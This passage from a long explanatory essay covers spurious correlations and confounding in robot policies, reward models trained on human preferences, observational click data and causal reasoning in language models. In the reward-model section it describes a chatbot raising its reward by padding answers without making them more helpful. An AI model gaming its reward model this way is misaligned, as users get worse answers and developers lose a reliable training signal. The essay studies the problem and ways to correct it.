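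The method assumes that the instruction, rather than the image, should determine the task. It also needs some data that break the correlation, because Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to apply the method by testing it on swapped pairings. They have not found a reliable way to choose the strength from familiar pairings alone.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that training a policy to predict future observations in a form that leaves out irrelevant visual details also reduces such shortcuts.

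### Editing images to break correlations

Recording every task in every setting is often too expensive, but software can change the setting in existing recordings. For the generated images in the camera experiment, Xing and colleagues redrew every image from the other camera's angle, so each task appeared equally often from both. In a separate experiment, they swapped the objects in the images, which lowered π0's shortcut score, previously 1.0 in simulation and 0.8 on a real robot. They haven't tested either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

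Editing can introduce a new shortcut if it leaves visible traces. In the camera experiment, the tissue-bag task appeared in real images from one camera and generated images from the other, while the snack-bag task had the opposite pattern. The camera angle and the traces together would identify the task exactly, though neither would alone. A policy that learned this combination would still choose the wrong bag when given a real image from the other camera. Redrawing the images from their original angle as well would put the same kind of traces on images from both angles. There is no direct evidence that π0 learned this shortcut, but it could be one reason why generated images worked less well than a third task.

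In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how many edited videos to add to the training data. Their software changes the background or lighting in the first frame, then generates the rest of the video, using outlines from the original to preserve the movements. The recorded actions stay the same, so if an edit distorts the position of the gripper or the cloth, the actions no longer match the images.

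They trained π0 to fold clothes using different mixtures of real and edited videos, then measured how far its predicted actions were from the actual ones. The table shows the errors relative to training on real videos alone.

| Edited videos per real video | Error on videos with a familiar look | Error on videos with a new look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
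| 3 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.03 |

Adding one edited video for each real one removed almost all the extra error on videos with a new look, but increased the error on familiar ones by about 70%. Adding more edited videos had little further benefit.

The quality of the editing also mattered. Tong and colleagues combined the two errors into a robustness score, which rises as the error on new-looking videos falls and drops if the error on familiar ones grows. Their own software scored 60.3 at its best mixture, compared with 35.2 and 22.4 for two other generative methods and 14.8 for simple background replacement.

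Tong and colleagues interpret the jump in error at three edited videos as the point where synthetic data begins to overwhelm the real signal. But the error fell again at four, which wouldn't happen if the quantity of edited data were the only problem. One bad training run could also explain the jump, and the table has no error bars. Tong and colleagues propose choosing the mixture before training, using a measure of how consistent the images' features are. For folding clothes, this selects one edited video per real one, close to the best result. For a second task, picking up a toy, it would select no edited videos, because the measure is highest without them.

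The tests on a physical robot, with 20 trials per condition, are more convincing. After training on the mixed data, π0's success at folding clothes against a new background rose from 10% to 85%, and its success at picking up the toy rose from 5% to 85%. Unfamiliarity, rather than a shortcut, may have caused part of the original failure, since the real videos all looked much alike. Success at folding clothes also rose in familiar surroundings, from 60% to 80%, even though the edited videos had increased the prediction error on familiar-looking recordings. As with the driving models, the error on recordings poorly predicted how well the policy would act.

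## Human preference data: rewards learned from correlated qualities

Chatbot developers collect data in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Helpful answers are often longer, so a reward model can predict people's choices from helpfulness, length or both. Here helpfulness is the core feature C, length is the shortcut S and the person's choice is the label Y.

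### Fitting rewards to choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so anything that raises both equally, such as an interesting prompt, cancels out.

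Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness H and length L:

r = w_H H + w_L L

If one answer is more helpful by d and also longer by d, the reward difference is (w_H + w_L)d. If this holds for every pair, even as d varies, we can learn only the sum of the weights from people's choices. This is the same problem the lender had, with helpfulness and length in place of debts and forecasts. The table gives three sets of weights that sum to 2, along with the chance that a person chooses the more helpful answer.

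| w_H | w_L | More helpful by 1, longer by 1 | More helpful by 1, same length | More helpful by 1, shorter by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

Only the first kind of pair occurs in the data, so all three reward models are equally accurate on the data. But a chatbot trained to raise its reward can write pairs of every kind. If the reward model has the weights in the bottom row, the chatbot could get a higher reward by padding its answers without making them more helpful.

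Developers usually reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. This limits the padding but doesn't correct the weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a reward model. It uses the same formula, so it has the same problem.

### Too few exceptions, or none

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, distinguish a statistical shortage of informative examples from true non-identifiability. The difference is easy to calculate for the two weights. Measure the differences in helpfulness and length in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With n comparisons, the standard error of either weight is at least about

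2 / √(n(1 − ρ²))

The table shows how many comparisons it takes to bring this down to 0.1. In conflicting pairs, the more helpful answer is the shorter one. Their share is calculated assuming that the differences are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Conflicting pairs | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 20,100 |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 200,100 |
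| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

As in the audio-video experiment, more data can overcome a nearly perfect correlation but not a perfect one. The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume measurements of helpfulness and length, whereas a reward model receives only text and has to learn to recognize helpfulness.

### Overlap between texts that never recur

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as a causal problem. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. A reward model has to predict what people would choose if they were shown new texts, possibly from a different source.

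This requires the usual assumptions of causal inference. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make whenever they saw those texts. No unobserved confounder may influence both the texts and the choice. The third assumption, positivity (or overlap), is hopeless for text if taken literally, because most possible pairs of answers will never appear in any dataset.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the requirement to latent factors, the underlying qualities of a text that affect people's choices. If a choice depends on the texts only through a few such qualities, the data can meet this requirement, called latent positivity, by including every relevant combination of those qualities rather than every text. A dataset can do this without containing any of the answers the chatbot will later write, as long as it includes some short helpful answers and some long unhelpful ones.

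Latent positivity is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the qualities. A developer who has balanced length against helpfulness may not have thought of politeness or formatting. The network also has to find the right qualities in the text, and data that separate them don't guarantee that it will, as Waterbirds showed.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran experiments on two public collections of prompts and answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that ordinary reward models fail when the causal assumptions don't hold, and that causal representation learning, which tries to separate the underlying factors inside the network, can make the models more robust.

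### Conflicting pairs and what a user values

The earlier paper *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) calculated how much correlated qualities can hide. It imagines a population in which half of the users always choose the more helpful answer and half always choose the more honest one. The task is to tell which kind a user is from a single choice.

If one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, the choice reveals the answer at once. If the same answer is better on both counts, both kinds of user choose it, and we can only guess. The best possible error rate is therefore half the share of pairs in which the qualities agree. For normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, this is

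1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The error is 0% when the two qualities always conflict (ρ = −1), 25% when they are unrelated and 50% when they always agree (ρ = 1).

More choices from the same user help only if some of the pairs conflict. At a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of pairs do. The error is 37% after one choice but only about 3% after ten, because at least one of the ten pairs probably conflicts. At a correlation of 1, the error is still 50% after a million choices.

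Kobalczyk and colleagues built a reward model that also takes a few of a user's earlier choices as input. They tested it on real answers from UltraFeedback, which are scored for helpfulness and honesty, with simulated users who chose by one score or the other. When the more helpful answer in every pair was the less honest one, an ordinary reward model was right 50% of the time, because half of the users chose each answer. With ten earlier choices, the new model nearly matched reward models trained separately for each kind of user.

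They then reduced the share of conflicting pairs in training. A model trained on 50% conflicting pairs did significantly worse than models trained on 75% or 100%. All of these models became less accurate when fewer of the user's earlier choices involved a conflict. Real users are less consistent than the simulated ones, so a single conflicting pair would reveal less about them.

### Aims that shape both the prompt and the choice

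In the examples so far, the pairs people judged were unrelated to what they valued. But when people write their own prompts, their reason for asking may also affect which answer they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say they are the first to explicitly identify and address this kind of confounding.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected, is an example. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe how its annotators worked in two modes. In one, they asked for help with open-ended tasks, such as writing a poem, and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, for example by asking how to hack a phone, and chose the safer answer. The aim is a common cause of the prompt and the choice:

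prompt ← aim → choice

Suppose each prompt gets one detailed answer and one cautious answer. Annotators who want help choose the detailed answer 90% of the time, and those checking safety choose it 20% of the time. Neither group's choices depend on the prompt, but the safety annotators write 90% of the risky prompts and only 10% of the ordinary ones.

| Prompt | From safety annotators | Detailed answer chosen in the data | Detailed answer chosen if each group judged half of the prompts |
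|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90% | 27% | 55% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 83% | 55% |

A reward model trained on these data would learn that people want caution when a prompt is risky. A developer may like that result, but the annotators' choices in this example don't mean that. Someone locked out of their own phone would be in the group that wants help, and would prefer the detailed answer 90% of the time.

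If the dataset records each annotator's aim u, an analyst can calculate the last column from the choices made under each aim:

P(choice | do(prompt, answers)) = Σ_u P(choice | prompt, answers, u) P(u)

For both kinds of prompt this is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%. This method differs from reweighting the X-rays by hospital but has the same goal. Both need overlap, which here means that each group must have written some prompts of each kind.

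### Clicks and votes in place of experiments

Companies also have large records of how the public responded to their texts, such as clicks on headlines or votes on answers. They could instead run controlled experiments that show different versions to randomly chosen readers, but these are expensive. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) asks whether the records are good enough to train language models.

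He gives the example of titles for holiday rentals. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model that attributes the extra bookings to the word might then use it to advertise a luxury property.

Loghmani took real answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote on answers. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views showed the same pattern, which suggests that more people were reading and voting early in the week. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. He then trained a small language model to imitate the answers, and afterward used DPO to train it to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

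| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After imitation | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Imitation alone roughly reproduced the share of Monday answers in the data, about one in seven. DPO then increased the use of a greeting that had nothing to do with an answer's quality. Monday answers had a small advantage in the training pairs. When only one of the two answers came from a Monday, it won 958 times and lost 887 times, or 52% to 48%. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Without a control greeting attached to random answers, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from this advantage rather than from other effects of DPO.

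To measure how useful such records are, Loghmani needed data where the true effect of a text was known. The news site Upworthy had tested alternative headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers. He trained one model on pairs of headlines from these experiments. He trained another on a single headline from each experiment and its click rate, as if the site had never tested an alternative. Click rates varied a lot from month to month, so a model trained on single headlines could confuse a good headline with a busy month. The headlines in each pair came from the same experiment, so differences between months did not affect the comparison.

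On new pairs from the experiments, the model trained on pairs had an AUC of 0.82 and the model trained on single headlines had an AUC of 0.74. The records were therefore useful, though less so than the experiments. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the single-headline model trained on only about a quarter as many headlines.

Choosing the training settings was also harder without an experiment. The best penalty on large weights was 18,000 when Loghmani tested on other single headlines, but 50,000 on the randomized pairs. A company with no experimental data would have chosen the weaker penalty, because its validation data would have contained the same monthly patterns as its training data.

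### Subtracting a known confounder

Loghmani proposes a correction called DeconfoundLM. It assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate parts:

outcome = effect of the text and other relevant features + effect of the confounders + noise

The method estimates the effect of the recorded confounders, subtracts it from each outcome and trains the reward model on what is left. Loghmani estimates this effect with an instrumental variable, a variable that changes the confounder and has no other connection with the outcome.

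He tested the method on sports headlines with simulated click rates. Let s be how positive the headline is, p the popularity of its topic and y the outcome:

y = s + 0.1p + noise

In the simpler simulation, popularity depended only on the region of the team in the headline, with East Coast teams the most popular. In the harder one, sad news was also more popular:

p = region − 10.5s + noise

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = −0.05s + 0.1 × region + noise. A positive headline raises the outcome, but this effect almost entirely disappears in the records because positive headlines tend to be about less popular topics.

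The table shows how positive the trained models' headlines were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in training | Simpler simulation | Harder simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| True effect of the headline, with noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Recorded outcome | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Recorded outcome, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |

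The model trained on the recorded outcome also mentioned East Coast teams in about 1,100 to 1,200 of 3,000 headlines, compared with about 500 for DeconfoundLM. Adding popularity as an input helped in the simpler simulation but hardly at all in the harder one, where popularity is nearly the inverse of the headline's mood. That makes the two hard to separate, just as the lender's debts and forecasts were when the lender added very little noise.

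The abstract of a workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* also compares DeconfoundLM with ODIN, a method that removes all influence of a known nuisance, such as length, from the reward. When the confounder was entangled with the text, DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and the other methods.

These results depend on Loghmani's assumption that sad events cause both sad headlines and high popularity, so that rewriting a headline wouldn't change the popularity of its topic. This assumption can't be confirmed from the simulated records. If sad headlines themselves attracted readers, the same equations would mean that making a headline more positive does lower the outcome slightly, and the uncorrected model would be right. Loghmani acknowledges a similar uncertainty about Upworthy, where click rates may have changed from month to month partly because the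 editors changed. He also considers completely removing confounding from text an open problem.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

In the Bradley-Terry formula, chance variation in people's choices is the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one answer to another. If everyone always chose the answer with the higher reward, we could tell which reward was higher but not by how much. Doubling every reward would make the recorded choices slightly more probable, and so would doubling them again, so no set of rewards would fit best. When 73% choose one answer over another and 98% choose it over a third, we can infer reward differences of about 1 and 4.

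This inference assumes that the variation comes from chance. Suppose again that 73% of people choose answer A over answer B. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B anyway. Or perhaps 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, because they have different aims that nobody recorded. A single choice from each person can't distinguish these explanations, but a second choice on the same pair can. In the first case, a person's two choices would agree about 61% of the time, and in the second they would always agree. (People may remember their first choice, so the second should come some time later.)

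Treating disagreement as chance can also distort the ranking. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that fitting one reward to people with different preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B. But if all three pairings are equally common in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward. If the data only compared A with B, A would get the higher reward. The ranking can therefore change with which pairs the developer collects, even when people's preferences stay the same.

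### Collecting better comparisons

If helpfulness and length rarely conflict, a developer can generate several answers to each prompt and ask people to compare the pairs where the two qualities do conflict. The experiments on helpfulness and honesty support this approach, at least for simulated users. The developer needs a rough measure of each quality to find these pairs, so the method can't balance a quality that nobody has thought to measure.

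Editing an answer can produce combinations of qualities that the chatbot never writes by itself. In the first example, length and helpfulness always rose together, so no number of the original pairs could show which set of weights was right. A developer could lengthen an answer by one unit without making it more helpful, then ask people to choose between the two versions. They would choose the longer one 50%, 73% or 88% of the time, depending on the weights. With 100 such pairs, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell the three apart.

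The calculation assumes that the edit changes only length. Padding may make an answer harder to follow, and edits may leave traces that a reward model can learn, as edits to the robots' images might have. If people do choose longer answers for their length, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should take that into account. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose collecting such edited pairs, but they haven't tested the idea.

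They also propose having annotators judge randomly assigned prompts instead of their own, so that the annotators' aims would no longer be correlated with the prompts. The Upworthy results are evidence for the value of randomized comparisons, though they concern the choice of headlines, not the assignment of prompts to people. However, someone judging another person's prompt may not know what that person needed. Random assignment also would not remove the correlation between length and helpfulness, which comes from the way the chatbot writes.

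The remaining option is to record the annotators' aims or ask them to explain their choices. Le and colleagues use recorded aims in a version of DPO that is supposed to apply the adjustment formula above. They tested it on HH-RLHF and on a collection of Reddit comparisons, where they used the community each question appeared in instead of the aim. The table shows how often three small models gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

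| Model | HH-RLHF: DPO | HH-RLHF: causal version | Reddit: DPO | Reddit: causal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 64.5% |

The causal version did better in every one of these tests, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs. If so, each figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way. When another language model judged the answers that the trained models wrote, the causal version beat DPO in five of six cases, by at most about 2 points, and lost in the sixth.

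The method also probably does not adjust for the aims at all. The adjustment formula needs the choices that people made under each aim. But the published algorithm adds every possible aim (or a random sample of them) in turn to the prompt of each comparison, and trains the model to reproduce the recorded choice under all of them. In the example with risky prompts, a model trained this way would learn that people choose the detailed answer 27% of the time whatever their aim, and averaging over the aims would give 27% again. To get 55%, the model would have to learn from each choice only under the aim that the annotator had.

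## Internet text: whether scale and diversity can replace the three conditions

Before a developer collects preferences, a chatbot's language model is pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody can balance this text by hand the way researchers balanced the photographs of birds, so developers rely on scale and diversity. They hope that a large enough collection will include the cow on the beach and the short but helpful answer.

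Some AI safety researchers have argued that a model can train on unlimited and varied text and still be causally confused, meaning that it is wrong about which parts of the world cause which. The first half of their argument is about hidden causes, which make a correlation stronger in some places than in others. The second half is about what happens when people use a model trained for prediction to decide what to do.

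### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

Suppose a collection of text records what people wear and what they buy, but not the weather. On sunny days, 80% of people wear shorts and 60% buy ice cream, independently of each other. On other days, 20% wear shorts and 10% buy ice cream. Shorts never affect whether anyone buys ice cream.

Where half the days are sunny, the share of people who wear shorts and also buy ice cream is

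0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 25%

Half the people there wear shorts, so a person in shorts has a 50% chance of buying ice cream. The table compares this place with one where a tenth of the days are sunny, and with an equal mixture of text from both places.

| | Half the days sunny | A tenth of the days sunny | Both places, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wear shorts | 50% | 26% | 38% |
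| People in shorts who buy ice cream | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| Other people who buy ice cream | 20% | 11% | 15% |
| People who would buy ice cream if someone put everybody in shorts | 35% | 15% | 25% |

The second row differs between the two places because shorts are better evidence of sunshine in the sunnier one. When somebody is wearing shorts, the chance of sun is 80% there and 31% in the other place.

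A model trained on the mixture, with no record of which place each example came from, learns that 42% of people in shorts buy ice cream. That figure is wrong in both places, although the training data included plenty of text from each. As with the pooled X-rays, more data from the same mixture would not help. The model's forecasts would be right in a new place only if shorts were as good evidence of sunshine there as in the mixture.

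If the text named the place, the model could learn 50% and 25% separately. This would fix the forecasts but not reveal the effect of shorts, because in both places people in shorts buy more ice cream than others. The bottom row gives the result of an intervention, which a model can't calculate from clothing and purchases alone without further assumptions.

### From predicting to acting

A model that only forecasts ice cream sales can do reasonably well by using shorts as evidence. But if a shop asks the same model how to sell more ice cream, it might recommend giving away shorts. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* distinguishes P(X | Y), which a model learns from static text, from P(X | do(A)), which it needs when it interacts with users, where A is the model's own action.

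Writing is a form of action for a language model, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In the training text, a person wrote the earlier words, so they were evidence of what that person knew. If the model makes up a date in a biography, it may use that date as evidence too and generate further details to fit. This resembles the driving model that braked only when its own brake light was already on.

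One reply is that developers can keep training a model after they release it. The argument's proponents answered that ordinary training on newer records might only replace the old shortcuts with new ones. Training on the results of the model's own actions would be better, since those actions are interventions, but a bad enough action could do serious harm before the model learned from it. They thought the most important open question was whether a modest amount of further training could correct what a model had learned in pretraining. Retraining the last layer corrected the bird classifiers, but the researchers in that case had a record of which backgrounds were misleading.

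### Inferring the weather from context

Another reply is that a large model can infer the hidden cause. Text about a person in shorts usually contains other clues, such as sunscreen, crowded beaches or what other people are wearing.

In the example, each person in shorts multiplies the odds of sunshine by 4 (80/20), and each person not in shorts divides them by 4. Suppose a text describes ten other people on the same day, eight of them in shorts. The odds of sunshine then rise by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. Even in a place where only a tenth of days are sunny, the chance of sunshine is now 99.8%. An eleventh person therefore has about a 60% chance of buying ice cream, whether or not they wear shorts and wherever the text comes from.

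So with enough context, the shortcut adds almost nothing to prediction, and the best predictor nearly ignores it. This is a good reply where the context exists, but for a single sentence about one person in shorts, the figures of 50% and 25% still apply.

The argument's proponents replied that a model can guess at hidden variables but can never determine which guess is right without a record of the environments or data from interventions. This seems too strong. If at least three recorded quantities depend on the weather and are otherwise independent, their joint distribution determines, with rare exceptions, how each of them depends on it. The data would not show that the hidden variable is called "weather", but forecasting doesn't require the name. This result assumes a particular causal structure, as did the tests for hidden confounding across hospitals.

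A model that infers the hidden cause can still be unsafe to act on. If an advertiser gave shorts to all ten people, their clothes would no longer be evidence of sunshine. In the less sunny place, the next person would have a 15% chance of buying ice cream, but a model that didn't account for the giveaway would predict about 60%.

One critic of the argument cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of hereditary factors he could not see. The proponents pointed out that Mendel had crossed his pea plants on purpose, so his data came from interventions.

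### Compression and the true structure

A third reply is based on the idea that learning to predict text is a form of compression. Shortcuts are shallow patterns that compress the data only a little. As models grow and compress the data better, fewer explanations can account for that level of compression, and the true causal structure is always one of them.

We can check this by counting the numbers each explanation needs. Without a theory, describing how often shorts and ice cream occur together takes three numbers for each place. An explanation based on sunshine takes four numbers that are the same everywhere (the chances of shorts and of ice cream, with and without sun), plus each place's share of sunny days.

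| Number of places | Separate description of each place | Explanation based on sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 300 | 104 |

With data from one place, the sunshine explanation is true but longer than the alternative, so preferring the shorter explanation favours the wrong one. With data from a hundred places, the sunshine explanation is about a third as long as the alternative. The theory that shorts cause people to buy ice cream at a fixed rate would be even shorter, but it doesn't fit the data because the rate changes from 50% to 25%. Diversity therefore helps, as a second environment did with the coloured digits, but only if the model can tell which pieces of text belong together.

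Compression can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well and are equally long. "Storks cause births" and "births cause storks" each need three numbers and produce identical data. Compression also doesn't remove a correlation that has almost no exceptions. When people asked DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, eight of the ten pictures had a red sign, possibly because nearly all the stop signs in its training data were red. And training by gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the shortest explanation, as the experiments with birds showed. The argument's proponents called this reply speculative but did not dismiss it.

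### Text that describes experiments

The strongest reason to expect more from text than from X-rays is that people write about causes. Most people learned that smoking causes lung cancer by reading or hearing it, without running a trial. A model trained on text that says so could learn it too. It could also learn general principles, for example that correlation isn't causation and that causes come before their effects.

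Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that, because of confounding, scale alone isn't enough for learning about causes. A learner also needs either an expert's knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions. But the internet contains both expert knowledge and reports of interventions, so this argument doesn't settle what a language model can learn from it.

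Suppose some of the text describes a trial in which a company gave shorts to randomly chosen people in the sunnier place. Of the people who chose to wear shorts, 50% bought ice cream, but of those who received them in the trial, only 35% did, the same as in the population as a whole. A model that learns to predict both kinds of text must learn that it matters how people came to be wearing shorts. If R records this, then

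P(ice cream | shorts, R = random trial) = P(ice cream | do(shorts))

A model trained on internet text only predicts what was recorded, but some of that text records other people's interventions. The data are passive because the model didn't choose what to do, but they would be purely observational only if nobody had set the variables on purpose. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem limits what a learner can conclude from purely observational data, so it doesn't apply in the same way to text that includes reports of experiments.

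The record has to be good enough, though. If the text doesn't mention how people got their shorts, and half of the people wearing them were given them at random, the model learns a figure of 42.5%, which is the wrong answer to both questions. If the company gave out shorts only when the sun was shining, 60% of the recipients would buy ice cream, and data from the giveaway would be more misleading than the ordinary data.

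The argument's proponents accepted that models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, and that this would take some causal reasoning, but they doubted that the reasoning would be robust. They treated whether a model applies such knowledge to its own predictions as a separate question. A model might explain confounding correctly when asked and still rely on shorts when it forecasts sales.

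### Learning to experiment from records

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what agents can learn from records of interventions. It examined whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments, provided that it could run its own afterwards.

In the simplest task, five variables, A to E, affected one another according to a causal graph that changed every time. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. D never affected E in those recordings, even indirectly, but it was the main way to influence E in the test.

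The agent experimented, discovered the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched several simpler rules, including two based on correlations and one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any one trial, it also learned to experiment only on those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in the recordings.

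The agent learned from the recordings how to find the causal fact it needed, so the recordings didn't have to contain the fact itself. The agent still had to intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing alone was not enough.

The expert also had no private information, because it worked out the graph from results that the recordings included. When experts know something that the recordings leave out, imitation can fail, as in the driving example with the unseen siren. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Pedro Ortega and others, which concluded that recordings alone are generally not enough to train an agent to imitate such an expert. The method Ortega and others proposed needs an expert who can respond during training.

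### Explanations in place of overlap

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a case with no overlap. The agent had to pick up one object from a group, and in training the correct object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. Nothing in the images or rewards showed which difference mattered. During training, the agent also had to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one of the three.

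At test time, one object had an unusual shape, another an unusual colour and a third an unusual texture. Agents trained with explanations about shape consistently chose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained with explanations about colour or texture chose the object that was unusual in that feature.

Because the features were perfectly correlated, the images and rewards fitted all three explanations equally well. The explanations given to an agent supplied the missing information, but the agent could not check them against the data and had to rely on whoever wrote them. A wrong explanation would have led it to the wrong feature just as reliably. Internet text contains many correct and many incorrect explanations, so a model that learns from them also has to learn which sources to trust.

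Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of a similar task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could find the answer when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The test used just three prompts per condition, with examples chosen because they worked well on the first two features.

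These results show that passive training can teach an experimental strategy, but the causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train on the results of their own actions to develop more robust strategies than models that only learn passively.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, for a broad class of decisions, an agent that is robust to enough changes in its situation must have learned something about causes.

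They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. The changes are interventions on individual variables in the environment, and random mixtures of such interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred. If the agent makes the best decision under every change, then for almost all environments an observer could use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward. If its decisions are only close to the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error shrinks as the decisions improve.

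To see how decisions can reveal a causal effect, suppose an agent earns a pound for correctly guessing whether the next customer will buy ice cream. In the sunnier place, someone has put everybody in shorts, and with probability q a promoter makes the customer buy. The chance of a purchase is then

q + 0.35(1 − q)

The best guess changes from "won't buy" to "will buy" when the probability of buying passes one half, which happens at q = 0.23. An agent that wrongly used the 50% figure for people who chose to wear shorts would switch as soon as q rose above zero. By varying q and noting when the agent switches, an observer can calculate the effect the agent expects the intervention to have.

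The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect the reward, which is true of a bet on ice cream but not of driving a car. Second, the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Otherwise, an agent could always make the same choice and wouldn't need to learn anything.

The theorem doesn't specify how an agent acquires its causal model, which could come from its own experiments, records of other people's experiments, or observational data combined with correct assumptions. If the training data and assumptions leave several causal models possible that would require different decisions, no training method can guarantee robustness to all the changes the theorem covers. Whether internet text leaves several such models possible is a separate question. The theorem also requires robustness to a far wider range of changes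 than any practical test includes, so a good score on a few new datasets doesn't prove that a model has learned the causes.

### Causal questions for language models

Recent tests have mostly examined whether language models can answer questions about causes. In 2023, GPT-4 answered only 64% of questions correctly on the CLadder benchmark, and its errors were concentrated on questions about interventions. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) reports how often newer models, tested on the CausalT5K benchmark, answered questions about interventions as though they were questions about correlations. Geng helped create CausalT5K.

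They then gave each model feedback on its mistakes. In one condition the feedback covered only the model's answer, and in the other it was a critique of the model's causal reasoning, which might point out a confounder the model had left out.

| Model | Intervention treated as correlation, in 1,360 scenarios | Mistakes corrected after feedback on the answer | Mistakes corrected after a causal critique |
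|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |

The low error rates of the best models are evidence against the strongest form of the scaling argument, that models trained mainly on text never learn to distinguish seeing from setting. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in about one scenario in 27, and newer models have since replaced it. But the error rates depend on how the questions are worded. When Chang and Geng reran Llama with updated prompts, its error rate fell from 15.1% to 3.8%, a drop almost as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2.

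The corrections suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it until someone drew attention to the causal structure. This evidence is weaker because it covers only about 50 mistakes for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude, and because the experimenters used the answer key to decide which answers to criticize. In another of their tests, authoritative critiques made GPT-3.5 and Gemini worse overall.

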